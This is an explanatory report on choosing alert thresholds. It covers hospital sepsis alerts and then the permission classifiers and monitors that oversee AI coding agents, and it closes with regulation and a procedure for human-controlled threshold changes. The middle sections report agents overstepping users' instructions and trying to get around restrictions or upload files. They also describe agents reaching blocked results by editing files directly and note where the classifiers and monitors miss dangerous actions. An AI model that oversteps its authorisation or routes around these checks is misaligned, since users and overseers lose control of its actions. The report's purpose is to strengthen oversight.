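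A hospital should set the alert threshold by expected loss, then check it against the number of alerts staff can answer. If the threshold produces two alerts a day and staff could answer six, there is no reason to send four more. If it produces ten and staff can answer only two, the hospital should work out how much harm another nurse would prevent before raising the threshold.

### When more alerts mean fewer responses

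People often stop answering alerts before they run out of time because so many turn out to be false. This is called alert fatigue, and the discussion so far has left it out. *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions* (2010), by Botzer, Meyer and colleagues, cites a 1995 laboratory experiment in which people responded more slowly and less often when a smaller share of warnings were correct. *Alarm Management in Intensive Care* reports that staff on the unit studied paused or ignored most alarms unless they were red, the most urgent kind.

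The two thresholds that Dutta and colleagues tested at Mass General Brigham show how much the staff's response rate could matter. Per 10,000 encounters, a threshold of 9 gives 242 correct alerts out of 2,115, while the higher threshold gives 176 out of about 880. If staff answered 80% of alerts at the higher threshold, they would respond to 141 patients with sepsis. They would have to answer at least 58% of alerts at a threshold of 9 to reach as many. If the extra alerts reduced the response rate to 50%, they would reach only 121, even though the system caught more cases.

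The expected-loss rule can include this effect. Let n be the number of alerts a day, c the number that are correct, and r the share that staff answer. If unanswered alerts cost nothing and prevent nothing, the daily benefit is:

r × (c × K × L − n × C)

One more alert, with probability p of being correct, adds r × (p × K × L − C). If it also lowers the response rate by a fraction f, the hospital loses f of the benefit it already had. Writing t for the ordinary threshold, C / (K × L), the extra alert is worth sending only if:

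p > t + f × (c − n × t)

In the earlier example, a $30 review prevented 60% of a $3,000 harm, so t was 1.7%. If a ward gets 20 alerts a day, three of them correct, and each additional alert lowers the response rate by 1% (for example, from 80% to 79.2%), the threshold rises to 1.7% + 1% × (3 − 0.33), or about 4.3%. Raising the threshold reduces the number of alerts, so the hospital would have to repeat the calculation until the threshold stopped changing.

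Few hospitals know their own f. Comparing busy weeks with quiet ones would exaggerate it, because staff have less time to answer alerts in busy weeks, whatever they think of them. A hospital could get a better estimate by switching wards between two thresholds in random order and recording how many alerts staff answer.

The formula may still understate the harm. Gadala and colleagues cite a mammography study in which more false prompts from a computer led readers to miss more signs of possible cancer in unmarked parts of the image. Staff who are tired of alerts may also become worse at finding cases on their own.

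Hospitals can often remove many alerts by adjusting their own thresholds. *The impact of wearable continuous vital sign monitoring on deterioration detection* describes a team that reviewed its alarm data every few days and asked clinical managers which limits it could safely widen. Alarms fell from 11.4 to 2.0 per patient per day. *Alert Reduction and Telemonitoring Process Optimization for Improving Efficiency* calculated that, in a programme for patients who measure their blood pressure at home, raising one threshold by 5 mmHg would cut alerts by 47%, and raising another by 10 mmHg would cut them by 54%. These figures don't measure whether having fewer alerts causes staff to miss patients who need help.

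### Whether individuals can set their own thresholds

Hospital staff differ from one another, as hospitals do, which seems a good reason to let each user adjust the alerts. But Meyer and Sheridan (2017), in *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds*, say that users struggle to collect the information they would need and to work out the right setting, especially because they react strongly to false alarms.

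The second obstacle is largely that one nurse sees too few sepsis cases to learn from experience which threshold is better. It takes about 80 cases at each of two thresholds to tell reliably whether one catches 80% and the other 60%. A nurse who looks after 500 patients a year, 2.9% of whom develop sepsis, would need more than five years at each threshold, and might never hear about some of the misses. MetroHealth recorded 1,850 cases in just over a year, so the hospital could collect enough cases to compare the thresholds in less than three weeks at each.

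#### Experiments with a simulated factory

Botzer and colleagues tested whether people can set a threshold when given the information. In their first experiment, 72 engineering students inspected simulated products. A red or green light was the only clue to whether a product was faulty, and the students chose how strong the evidence had to be before the light turned red. They knew how common faults were and what each error cost. They could change the threshold after every ten products, and they earned more money if they made fewer costly mistakes.

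One group received no further information. A second saw how often a red light and a green light would each be right at the threshold they were considering (the predictive values). A third saw what share of faulty products would turn the light red and what share of good ones would leave it green (the detection rates). The researchers then either raised the fault rate from 15% to 85% or changed the costs so that the more expensive error became the cheaper one. The table shows how far the students moved their thresholds on the researchers' logarithmic scale.

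| | Change in fault rate | Change in costs |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible adjustment | 3.5 | 1.75 |
| Students who saw predictive values | 3.6 | 0.2 |
| Students who saw detection rates | 1.2 | 0.8 |

Students who saw predictive values adjusted almost perfectly to the fault rate but practically ignored the costs. They lost the fewest points, averaging 8.7 per product, compared with 9.9 for those who saw detection rates and 11.8 for those who saw neither.

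A second experiment, with 57 students, showed the same pattern. This time the correct adjustment was 2.6 for both changes. Students who saw predictive values moved the threshold by 2.9 when the fault rate changed, but by only 0.9 when the costs did.

The students' explanations suggest why. Many aimed for about 95% on one of the percentages in front of them and about 85% on the other, whatever the errors cost. This worked when faults were common or fairly rare. But Botzer and colleagues predict that if fewer than one case in 1,000 were faulty, people would set an extremely high threshold to keep most warnings correct, and would miss nearly every fault. Likewise, a hospital team that wanted 80% of its sepsis alerts to be correct could not use the Epic model at Mass General Brigham, where no threshold made more than 50% of alerts correct.

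This is another reason to add costs to a table like Toronto's, which shows clinicians the share of alerts that are correct. Botzer and colleagues go further and recommend that designers calculate the threshold from the costs and set it automatically whenever possible. The students in their experiment had no experience of the task and little at stake, so trained clinicians might do better. In an earlier experiment that they cite, participants moved the threshold in the wrong direction about 30% of the time but still performed nearly as well as people whose thresholds a computer had optimised.

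#### A spell-checker with two settings

The best threshold may also depend on the user's skill. Gadala and colleagues asked 47 people to correct spelling mistakes with a simulated spell-checker. Each person edited an easy and a difficult text at a sensitive setting, which marked more words, and another easy and difficult text at a stricter setting. Both settings produced the same total number of errors, but the sensitive one produced more false alarms and the strict one more misses.

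On the easy texts, skilled editors left 30% fewer errors with the sensitive setting, while weaker editors did better with the strict one. On the difficult texts, weaker editors did better with the sensitive setting, and the choice of setting made almost no difference to skilled editors. A plausible rule such as "give beginners more alerts" would therefore have been right for the difficult texts but wrong for the easy ones.

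The exact pattern is less certain than the general point. On the easy texts, the link between skill and the better setting was statistically significant when the researchers measured skill by errors in the same editing task, but not when they used a separate dictation test. On average, the sensitive setting was slightly better on both kinds of text, so a company that had to pick one setting for all users would have lost little by choosing it.

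Thirty-five of the participants said which setting they preferred, and they were not significantly more likely to prefer the one that had helped them more. Neither skilled editors nor people for whom the difference was large judged better than the others. Participants gave their preference afterwards, without having been told their results, and did not set a threshold themselves. Even so, an organisation that wants to fit thresholds to its users should measure how they perform at each setting rather than ask which they prefer.

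### When local choice is better

Letting a hospital choose its own threshold works better than setting one centrally when its patients, costs or staffing differ enough to change the threshold, and it has enough data to measure the difference. The four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study meet both conditions. A hospital with 20 sepsis cases a year meets the first but has too little data to meet the second. If its threshold caught 60% of those cases, the true rate could be from about 40% to 80%. It would do better to start with the threshold of a larger hospital with similar patients, count its own alerts, and pool its results with other small hospitals. Most companies that monitor AI coding agents are in the same position, because they have many alerts but few confirmed harms.

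The people who choose the threshold should also have to deal with both false alarms and misses. Nurses deal with false alarms every day but may rarely hear about a miss, while a manager who worries about lawsuits hears about the misses but doesn't answer the alerts. Either group alone is likely to set a poor threshold, so both should agree on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, and an analyst can then calculate the threshold from that ratio. If much of the harm falls on people outside the hospital, as with antibiotic resistance, a central body should still limit how far the hospital can move the threshold.

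Individual users should usually have less freedom than the hospital, but they often have information about a patient that the model lacks. In the home-monitoring programme, doctors could accept a low heart rate in a patient who had no symptoms, or a higher blood pressure in one who couldn't tolerate the drugs. Adjusting the thresholds for three such patients would have removed 265 alerts. A clinician who makes such a change should record the reason and a date to review it, so that the change doesn't outlast the patient's condition. A clinician who finds the alerts annoying also has a legitimate complaint, but the hospital should respond by re-examining the threshold for the whole ward.

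## Sharing the threshold between developer, customer and model

Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. By default, it used to ask the user before running a command or changing a file. In auto mode, a second model called the classifier checks the agent's proposed actions instead, and allows or blocks each one. Anthropic introduced auto mode as an option in March 2026, and by late November it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan.

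### Who sets what

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the company and its customers share the work of instructing the classifier. Anthropic writes the instructions, which are the same for everyone apart from three sections that customers can edit: the systems to trust, the actions to block and the exceptions to allow.

| Part of the decision | Who sets it |
|---|---|
| Which actions skip the classifier | Anthropic, plus the customer's own permission rules |
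| How to judge what an action does and whether the user authorised it | Anthropic |
| How cautious to be | Anthropic |
| Which code repositories, websites and storage to trust | The customer |
| What to block, and the exceptions | Anthropic supplies defaults that customers can extend or replace |
| Whether a particular action may run | The classifier |
| When to return control to a person | Anthropic, after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session |

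The classifier works in two stages. The first answers yes or no without reasoning and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it allows the action, the action runs. If not, the second stage reasons about the same information and makes the final decision. The wording of the instructions therefore sets much of the threshold, so it has to be measured by testing, like other implicit thresholds.

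Customers can make the classifier stricter or more lenient about particular actions. Anthropic's configuration guide divides block rules into soft and hard ones. A soft rule doesn't apply if the user specifically asks for the action. For example, the agent may overwrite a project's shared history if the user says "force-push this branch", but not if the user only says "clean up the repo". A hard rule applies whatever the user asks. The built-in hard rule blocks sending private data to outsiders.

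These settings also let customers weaken their protection by accident. A company that writes its own list of hard rules loses the default rules if it forgets to include them. An individual developer's exception can override a company's soft rule. If a company wants to be certain that an action never runs, it should use an ordinary permission rule, which software enforces before the classifier sees the action.

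Customers can't change the limits of three and 20 blocks, but Anthropic has changed what happens when an agent reaches one with nobody present. In March, Claude Code would end the run. Now, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the action stays blocked but the agent keeps working. An unattended agent can therefore keep trying other approaches after reaching a limit that would bring in a person during an interactive session.

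### What the second stage costs

Anthropic tested the classifier in March on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work and on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the dangerous ones. Adding the second stage cut needless blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The table applies these rates to a million actions at two possible base rates.

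| Dangerous actions | Stages used | Needless blocks | Misses | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | First only | 84,915 | 66 | 1.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | Both | 3,996 | 170 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | First only | 84,992 | 7 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | Both | 4,000 | 17 | 2% |

If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the second stage avoids 80,919 needless blocks and adds 104 misses:

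80,919 / 104 ≈ 780

The second stage is therefore worth adding only if a miss is less than about 780 times as bad as a needless block. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, the second stage prevents just as many needless blocks but causes only a tenth as many extra misses, so the limit rises to about 7,800.

A needless block usually costs very little, because the agent sees the reason and tries another way. If each one wastes 10 cents of computing and delay, a ratio of 780 means the second stage is worth using only when the average extra miss costs less than $78, or $780 at the lower base rate. Restoring a deleted test file costs less than that, while losing a production database (the live data a business runs on) could cost thousands of times more.

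Needless blocks do more harm as they add up, however. An agent that did nothing wrong would reach the limit of 20 blocks, and start asking the user for permission again, after about 235 actions with the first stage alone and about 5,000 with both. Someone who leaves an agent working overnight would get little done without the second stage, which is a good reason for Anthropic to include it by default.

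The calculation rests on only 52 dangerous cases. A miss rate of 17% corresponds to nine of them, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. (The first stage's 6.6% isn't a whole number of cases out of 52, perhaps because Anthropic averaged several runs.) The increase in misses is about as uncertain. At a base rate of one in 1,000, the break-even ratio could be from about 370 to 1,700. Anthropic could narrow this range by collecting more cases, but it also needs to know the base rate, since a tenfold error in that rate changes the ratio tenfold.

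One ratio can't suit every customer either. A student's practice project and a bank's payment system get the same instruction about caution, though a miss at the bank could do far more damage. The bank can add hard rules for its most sensitive systems, or require a person's approval for particular commands. That would lower the threshold for the actions that could harm it most, without interrupting routine work more often.

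### People who approve almost everything

Anthropic reported in March that users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August they approved 97%, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that a rate this high suggests many users approve prompts without reading them.

The approval rate alone is weak evidence of this. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts. Users also reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them before it starts work, so they are willing to disagree when the question seems worth their attention.

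Anthropic ran an experiment that gives better evidence. Through a research vendor, it had 1,053 paid professional testers work on a coding task. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped the command in 143 cases (13.6%), while the classifier blocked the same commands in 937 cases (89%). Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

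The testers caught only six commands that the classifier let through, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, but it would have interrupted people all day. By the expected-loss rule, if the two checks cost the same, asking one of these testers is justified only when the risk is 6.5 times the level that justifies running the classifier. A person's time also costs more than running the classifier.

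These testers had less reason to be careful than most users, because they were working in an artificial environment where a mistake would not destroy their own code. They were also judging commands for a project they hardly knew. The study counted only dangerous commands, so we don't know how many harmless ones the testers would have stopped. If many testers saw the same few commands, the classifier's 89% is based on much less evidence than 1,053 separate cases would provide. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to make auto mode the default.

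The study also used clearly dangerous commands, whereas the classifier's real mistakes tend to be subtler. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Users can often spot this mistake more easily than the classifier can, but only if they read the prompt.

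Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged in each mode. The experiment is better evidence that people miss more than the classifier, because it had both judge the same commands.

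A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off, and for those users almost any classifier is an improvement. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. That advice is compatible with the experiment if a company requires approval only for a few important commands, so that prompts are rare enough for people to read them.

### Why an independent test found 81% misses

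Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic did. They gave Claude Code 128 requests to cancel jobs, restart services, or clean up files and branches (separate lines of work on the same code). Each request had a clear goal but left open exactly what the agent could touch or how much risk was acceptable. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

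Some of the agent's actions never reached the classifier, so no change to its threshold would have stopped them. Anthropic lets the agent edit files inside the project without a check because developers can usually review and reverse such edits. In the test, these edits made up 36.8% of the actions that changed anything. When the usual clean-up tool was unavailable, the agent often got the same result by editing a file directly. Among the 160 actions that the classifier did check, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

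Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the choice of cases. Anthropic's 52 cases were real actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. If people overlook most dangerous commands, as the August experiment suggests, that set will contain too few subtle ones. Ji and colleagues, by contrast, made every request ambiguous, so their 81% is a poor estimate of how often auto mode misses dangerous actions in ordinary work.

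In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reran the same 128 requests in November with newer models. They also tested Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and Qwen Code, an open-source one. Claude Code's classifier blocked 11 of 24 actions that went too far (46%) and 19 of 52 that were allowed (37%), a difference small enough to be chance.

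The classifier had little chance of telling forbidden actions from permitted ones, because 132 of the 143 forbidden actions across the three products broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The benchmark's answer key allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, but nobody had told the agent or the classifier. Many of the actions scored as misses were disagreements about the definition of harm, as with the two definitions of sepsis.

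Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating what the agent could act on, for example only those files in the development area that belonged to a named user and component. The checkers judged the same actions again.

| | Misses, original request | Misses, limits stated | Needless blocks, original request | Needless blocks, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
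| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell because the checkers had better information. A stricter threshold would have been a poor substitute. Of the nine models tried on the original requests under a common procedure, the one that best separated forbidden from permitted actions still missed 29% of the forbidden ones and blocked 30% of the permitted ones.

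Stating the limits also changed what the agents tried to do. In 384 new runs with the extra sentence, none of the three agents proposed a forbidden action, and Claude Code finished 94% of its tasks correctly, up from 25%. The researchers took these sentences from the answer key, so the limits were always complete and correct. A busy developer would leave some out, which would reduce the benefit.

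The customer should supply these limits, since Anthropic can't know which files belong to whom. But the developer has to give the classifier enough information to apply them. Claude Code hides the results of earlier commands from its classifier so that hostile text in a file can't influence the decision. The classifier may therefore see a command to cancel job 4172 but not whose job it is. When the limits were stated in the common procedure, showing the checker those results cut misses on job cancellations from 60% to 4%. Anthropic accepts a higher risk of misses in exchange for protection against manipulation, a choice that customers can't easily make for themselves.

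#### Changing the classifier's model

Customers can now choose which model acts as the classifier, but switching to a more capable one can increase needless blocks. Yang and colleagues replaced Claude Sonnet 5 with the stronger Claude Opus 5.5 and kept the approval thresholds that Claude Code uses for Sonnet 5. Misses fell from 10 of 24 to one, but Opus 5.5 had refused to answer all 197 second-stage requests, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. In a separate set of 224 permitted actions, needless blocks rose from 23 to 134.

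Someone who looked only at misses would have thought the new model much better. Even the original model was inconsistent, missing 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions on three occasions. A company that changes the classifier's model should therefore test it several times on both permitted and forbidden actions.

### OpenAI's checks before and after an action

OpenAI added a similar check to Codex in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) explains that the agent works freely inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and that a separate agent approves or denies any action outside it. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 720 needed a review and the reviewer denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and asked the user after the other three, whereas without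 the reviewer it would have interrupted the user 720 times.

The snapshot also gives a rough idea of the base rate. In OpenAI's tests on synthetic cases, the reviewer caught 90.3% of the actions in which an agent overstepped its instructions. If it did as well in the snapshot and all seven denials were correct, about eight actions in 10,000 were dangerous. Some denials were probably mistaken, which would lower the true rate, but harmful actions inside the sandbox would raise it. At eight in 10,000, the break-even ratio for Claude Code's second stage would be about 970. Anthropic's users may give their agents quite different work, so this is only a plausible order of magnitude.

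The division of responsibility in Codex is much the same as in Claude Code. OpenAI publishes the reviewer's policy, and companies or individual users can customise it. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that the reviewer can approve low-risk actions, and high-risk ones if the user has sufficiently authorised them.

Under that rule, a low-risk action may go ahead even if it breaks the user's instructions. In one test by Yang and colleagues with the limits stated, the Codex reviewer rated 76 of the 84 forbidden actions as poorly authorised. Of these, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually because the effects seemed small or reversible. A customer who has explicitly forbidden an action probably doesn't want the model to weigh that instruction against the size of the damage. The developer could prevent this with ordinary code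 that blocks every action the model rates as poorly authorised.

OpenAI also monitors the coding agents its employees use, after the agents have acted. In March 2026, this monitor used GPT-5.4 Thinking and covered 99.9% of the company's internal coding traffic. It reads everything the agent saw and did, including the agent's written reasoning, and rates the severity of each case. People review the more severe cases within 30 minutes. As of that month, the monitor had found agents trying to get around restrictions or upload files to the public internet, but no deliberate sabotage.

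A false alarm from this monitor takes up a reviewer's time but doesn't interrupt the agent. However, a review half an hour later may be too late. If the delay halved the share of the harm that a review prevents, the threshold would double. If the agent had already deleted the only copy of a file, the review couldn't prevent that harm, though it might stop the agent from deleting another file.

Trębacz and colleagues recommend using both kinds of check, because an agent that hides its intentions could make a harmful request look innocent, or do harm inside the sandbox, where the reviewer never looks. A monitor that reads the whole session is more likely to notice either. However, its severity rating determines which cases people see. If it rates a serious case as minor, nobody will correct the mistake unless someone audits the cases below the threshold.

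## Keeping the threshold under human oversight

Suppose a ward's alert threshold is 25, and a patient whose score never rose above 22 develops sepsis. No alert appeared, and the family wants to know why. How well the hospital can answer depends on whether people chose the threshold, an algorithm fitted it to data, or a language model judged the case without a written threshold.

### What an overseer can check

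If people fixed the threshold at 25 and the system sent no alert, the explanation is simply that the score was too low. An overseer can look up who chose 25 and ask whether the reasons still hold. Often they don't, because conditions change while the threshold stays the same, as with the British pest thresholds that were at least 20 years old.

Overseers who check only the threshold can also miss a change in the system. If the supplier retrains the model and every score falls by a fifth, a patient who would have scored 30 now scores 24 and gets no alert, although the threshold is still 25. Overseers therefore also have to check the model version and the distribution of scores.

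A learned threshold can adapt to such changes, but the overseer needs to know what the threshold was when the patient was on the ward. Under the continual updating rule described earlier, each harmful case that the system catches raises the threshold by 0.05 points. Nobody would notice one such step, but 200 catches in a row would raise the threshold from 25 to 35. Unless the hospital kept a log of each day's threshold and the cases that moved it, nobody can tell whether the same patient would have triggered an alert a month earlier.

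An overseer can only infer an implicit threshold from the model's behaviour. One way is to take a case the model missed, run it 20 more times and count the alerts. If the model raises an alert 8 times, the miss was partly bad luck, though with so few repeats the true alert rate could be from about 20% to 60%. This works only if the hospital kept the exact model version, instructions and patient data. The overseer can also ask the model why it raised no alert, but its answer may be wrong, since language models have struggled to describe the trade-offs between errors that their own diagnoses imply.

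### Who answers for a miss

| Threshold | Who can explain an intervention | Who should answer for a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Whoever chose the number | Whoever had the power to revise it |
| Learned | Whoever runs the algorithm, if there is a log | Whoever chose the fitting rule and its limits |
| Implicit | Nobody fully, though testers can estimate how likely it was | Whoever let the model decide, and the developer for any change it didn't disclose |

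The last column shows who should have to explain the miss and correct its cause. It doesn't cover who has to pay compensation, which depends on the country and the contracts.

An algorithm can't compensate a family or lose its licence, so people have to answer for what it does. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn that poorly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. They distinguish at least three layers of oversight. In a hospital, a nurse or doctor can override a single output as it appears, developers can monitor results across many cases and retrain the system, and a compliance officer can require the developers to do so.

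The patient who scored 22 shows why the layers matter. A nurse can't respond to an alert that never appeared and may have no power to change the threshold. The nurse is still responsible for noticing a patient who looks ill, but the people who set the threshold at 25 should answer for the missing alert. If the supplier retrained the model without telling the hospital, the supplier should answer for it instead.

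### Change control plans for medical devices

In the United States, a medical device manufacturer generally has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This would be slow for an alarm that the manufacturer retrains often. In December 2022, Congress gave manufacturers an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes future changes and how it will test them, and the FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application.

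FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan for an AI device should contain:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change, how often it will happen, whether people or software will make it, and whether it will apply everywhere or only at certain sites.
- The modification protocol covers the data, the retraining, the tests and the results that a new version must achieve, as well as how the manufacturer will release it and tell users.
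- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests control the risks.

*FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) reports that FDA issued final guidance on these plans again in August 2025. According to StarFish Medical, a consultancy, that version keeps the 2024 text's example of an intensive-care alarm. In the example, the manufacturer wants to retrain the alarm's model to reduce false alarms. The plan allows this if false alarms fall significantly and the share of real emergencies caught stays within a fixed margin of the original device's.

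Comparing each new version with the original device keeps small losses from adding up beyond the allowed margin. Suppose the original alarm catches 90% of emergencies and the margin is three percentage points. If the manufacturer compared each version only with the one before, five updates that each lost two points could all pass, and the alarm would end up catching 80%. If it compared each version with the original, the second update would fail because the total loss would be four points.

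The test also has to include enough emergencies. With 500, a new version that caught 90% of them would narrowly pass, because the 95% confidence interval would start slightly above 87%. With only 100, the interval would start at about 83%, so a version as good as the original would fail. A manufacturer therefore can't use the plan to make a change unless it has enough data to show that the change is safe.

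A plan also limits changes to the definition of harm. In another of FDA's examples, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in its protocol. The manufacturer then needs a new application, even though the plan covered the retraining. Without this rule, a manufacturer could make an alarm look better by changing what counts as an emergency.

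FDA suggests that manufacturers limit how far the changes that software makes automatically can go. It also asks whether there are criteria for returning devices to an earlier version, and whether users can read about an update beforehand or decline it. The guidance is only advice, but an authorised plan has legal force. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, FDA can seek to seize the device or obtain a court order against the manufacturer.

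These plans cover changes that manufacturers make. They don't tell a hospital how to choose a setting that the device already lets it adjust, so the hospital needs its own rules.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, developers of AI systems that the EU classes as high-risk must design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much.

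Article 14 doesn't specify who should set a threshold or how high it should be. It also doesn't generally require a person to approve each output, although two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. A hospital could therefore let an algorithm adjust an alert threshold and still comply, provided that staff understood the alerts and could overrule them. But staff can't catch a missed case by overruling alerts, so overseers also need information about the cases in which the system issued no alert.

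These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, changed the timetable because technical standards and national arrangements for checking compliance were late. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

| Kind of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and migration | 2 December 2027 |
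| AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The later date applies to a hospital alarm that counts as a high-risk medical device. A monitor on a company's coding agents will usually fit neither category, so any similar safeguards would be voluntary.

The amendment also narrows the definition of a safety component, which helps determine whether AI in a regulated product is high-risk. The definition now depends on the provider's intended purpose and excludes software meant only for things like convenience or efficiency. A provider's description of its product can therefore affect whether Article 14 applies, so buyers have reason to ask for the same information whether or not it does.

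### Advisory and binding pest thresholds

Most European countries treat pest thresholds as advice, while Switzerland makes them binding. *Integrated pest management strategies for cabbage stem flea beetle* describes how farmers often disregard thresholds that are only advice. Advisers tell them to spray oilseed rape only when the beetles exceed the threshold, but they often spray the same crop several times with pyrethroids, sometimes before any beetles arrive. An early spray may be a cheap way for one farmer to protect a crop. When many farmers spray early, they favour resistant beetles, and all of them lose an insecticide with few alternatives.

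A binding threshold can stop farmers from passing this cost on to each other, but it doesn't guarantee compliance. An inspector who arrives a month later can't repeat the larva count, so a farmer who wants to spray can report six larvae per plant instead of four. There is little evidence on how far Swiss farmers comply, so it would be wrong to assume that a binding threshold solves the problem.

Compliance is easier to check when officials do the counting and the required action is visible. *Western Corn Rootworm (Diabrotica virgifera virgifera LeConte) in Europe* describes such a rule in Switzerland, where officials monitor around 150 traps each year. If a trap catches the beetle, farmers within 10 kilometres may not grow maize in the same field two years running. Anyone can see whether a field has maize in it again. A single catch triggers the rule, so it isn't an economic threshold, and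 it compels farmers to act instead of limiting when they may spray. Nobody has reported damage from the larvae in Switzerland so far, probably because of the rule and the small number of beetles.

If a threshold is binding, people must follow it even when it is wrong. In the UK, the threshold for flea beetle larvae was five per plant until 2007, when advisers lowered it to two because spraying pyrethroids had proved profitable at that level. They restored it to five in 2013 because resistant beetles had made spraying less effective. If five had been binding in 2008, a farmer with three larvae per plant could not have sprayed, even though spraying was apparently worthwhile. Neither revision was based on a measured relation between larvae and yield, which is another reason not to enforce the exact number by law.

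An AI supplier's suggested threshold is advice, but a limit built into the software is binding without an inspector to enforce it. An organisation can therefore strictly enforce a range of acceptable thresholds while letting the exact threshold change within that range as evidence comes in.

### A procedure for bounded changes

The following procedure lets an algorithm adjust a threshold within limits that people control. It uses the earlier example of a $30 review that prevents 60% of the harm.

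1. People write down what counts as harm, what a review and a harm cost, how much of the harm a review prevents, and the highest miss rate they will tolerate.
2. They calculate a range of thresholds from the uncertainty in those figures. If a harm costs between $2,000 and $5,000, the threshold should be between 30 / (0.6 × 5,000), or 1%, and 30 / (0.6 × 2,000), or 2.5%.
3. The algorithm may move the threshold within that range, but by no more than, say, 0.2 percentage points a week. It can use conformal risk control or another fitting method.
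4. Before a new threshold takes effect, software tests it on cases that the algorithm didn't use for fitting. The miss rate must stay below the tolerated limit and within an agreed margin of the last version that people approved.
5. A named person must approve any move outside the range. That person also decides what to do if no threshold within the range meets the limit on misses.
6. Software records each version with its date, threshold, model, instructions, data, test results and the reason for the change. It also records the score of every case, including those without an alert.
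7. People agree in advance what will trigger a return to an earlier version, such as a serious miss or a sudden doubling of alerts.
8. A new model, prompt or set of tools suspends automatic changes until the system passes a new test and a person approves it.

The range and the miss limit can conflict. Suppose only a threshold of 0.5% would keep misses below 5%. At that threshold, the company would pay $30 per review, even for reviews that prevent as little as $9 of harm, using the $3,000 estimate. The people in charge might accept that cost, relax the limit on misses or pay for a better model. An algorithm shouldn't make this choice for them, because it depends on how they value the harm.

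Raising the threshold needs more caution than lowering it. If the algorithm sets the threshold too low, staff soon notice the extra alerts, but if it sets the threshold too high, the alerts stop and the misses may stay hidden. Successful interventions can also make correct alerts look false, because the predicted problem never occurs, and this can lead the algorithm to raise the threshold. A company could therefore let the algorithm lower the threshold on its own, but require a recent audit of cases below the threshold before any increase.

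When staff return to an earlier version, they should restore the old model and the old threshold together, because a score of 25 may mean something different under each model. Restoring them doesn't help cases the faulty version has already missed, so staff should also rescore the cases it didn't flag and review any that the restored version flags, if there is still time to act.

When a threshold is implicit, software has no number to limit. The company can instead set an acceptable range for how often the model escalates a fixed set of cases, and use the tests described earlier to check that the model stays within it.

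### Looking for misses below the threshold

People who review only the alerts can find false alarms but not misses. To find misses, they also have to review a random sample of the cases in which the system raised no alert. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will track misdiagnoses that don't qualify as adverse events, and reviewing such a sample is one way to do it.

Suppose reviewers check 300 randomly chosen cases below the threshold and find no harm. If the true harm rate there were 1%, the chance of finding none would be:

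0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

A clean sample would therefore be unlikely, so the reviewers can say with 95% confidence that the harm rate is below about 1%. For other sample sizes, they can closely approximate the limit by dividing three by the number of cases. A clean sample of 600 gives a limit of 0.5%, and one of 3,000 gives 0.1%.

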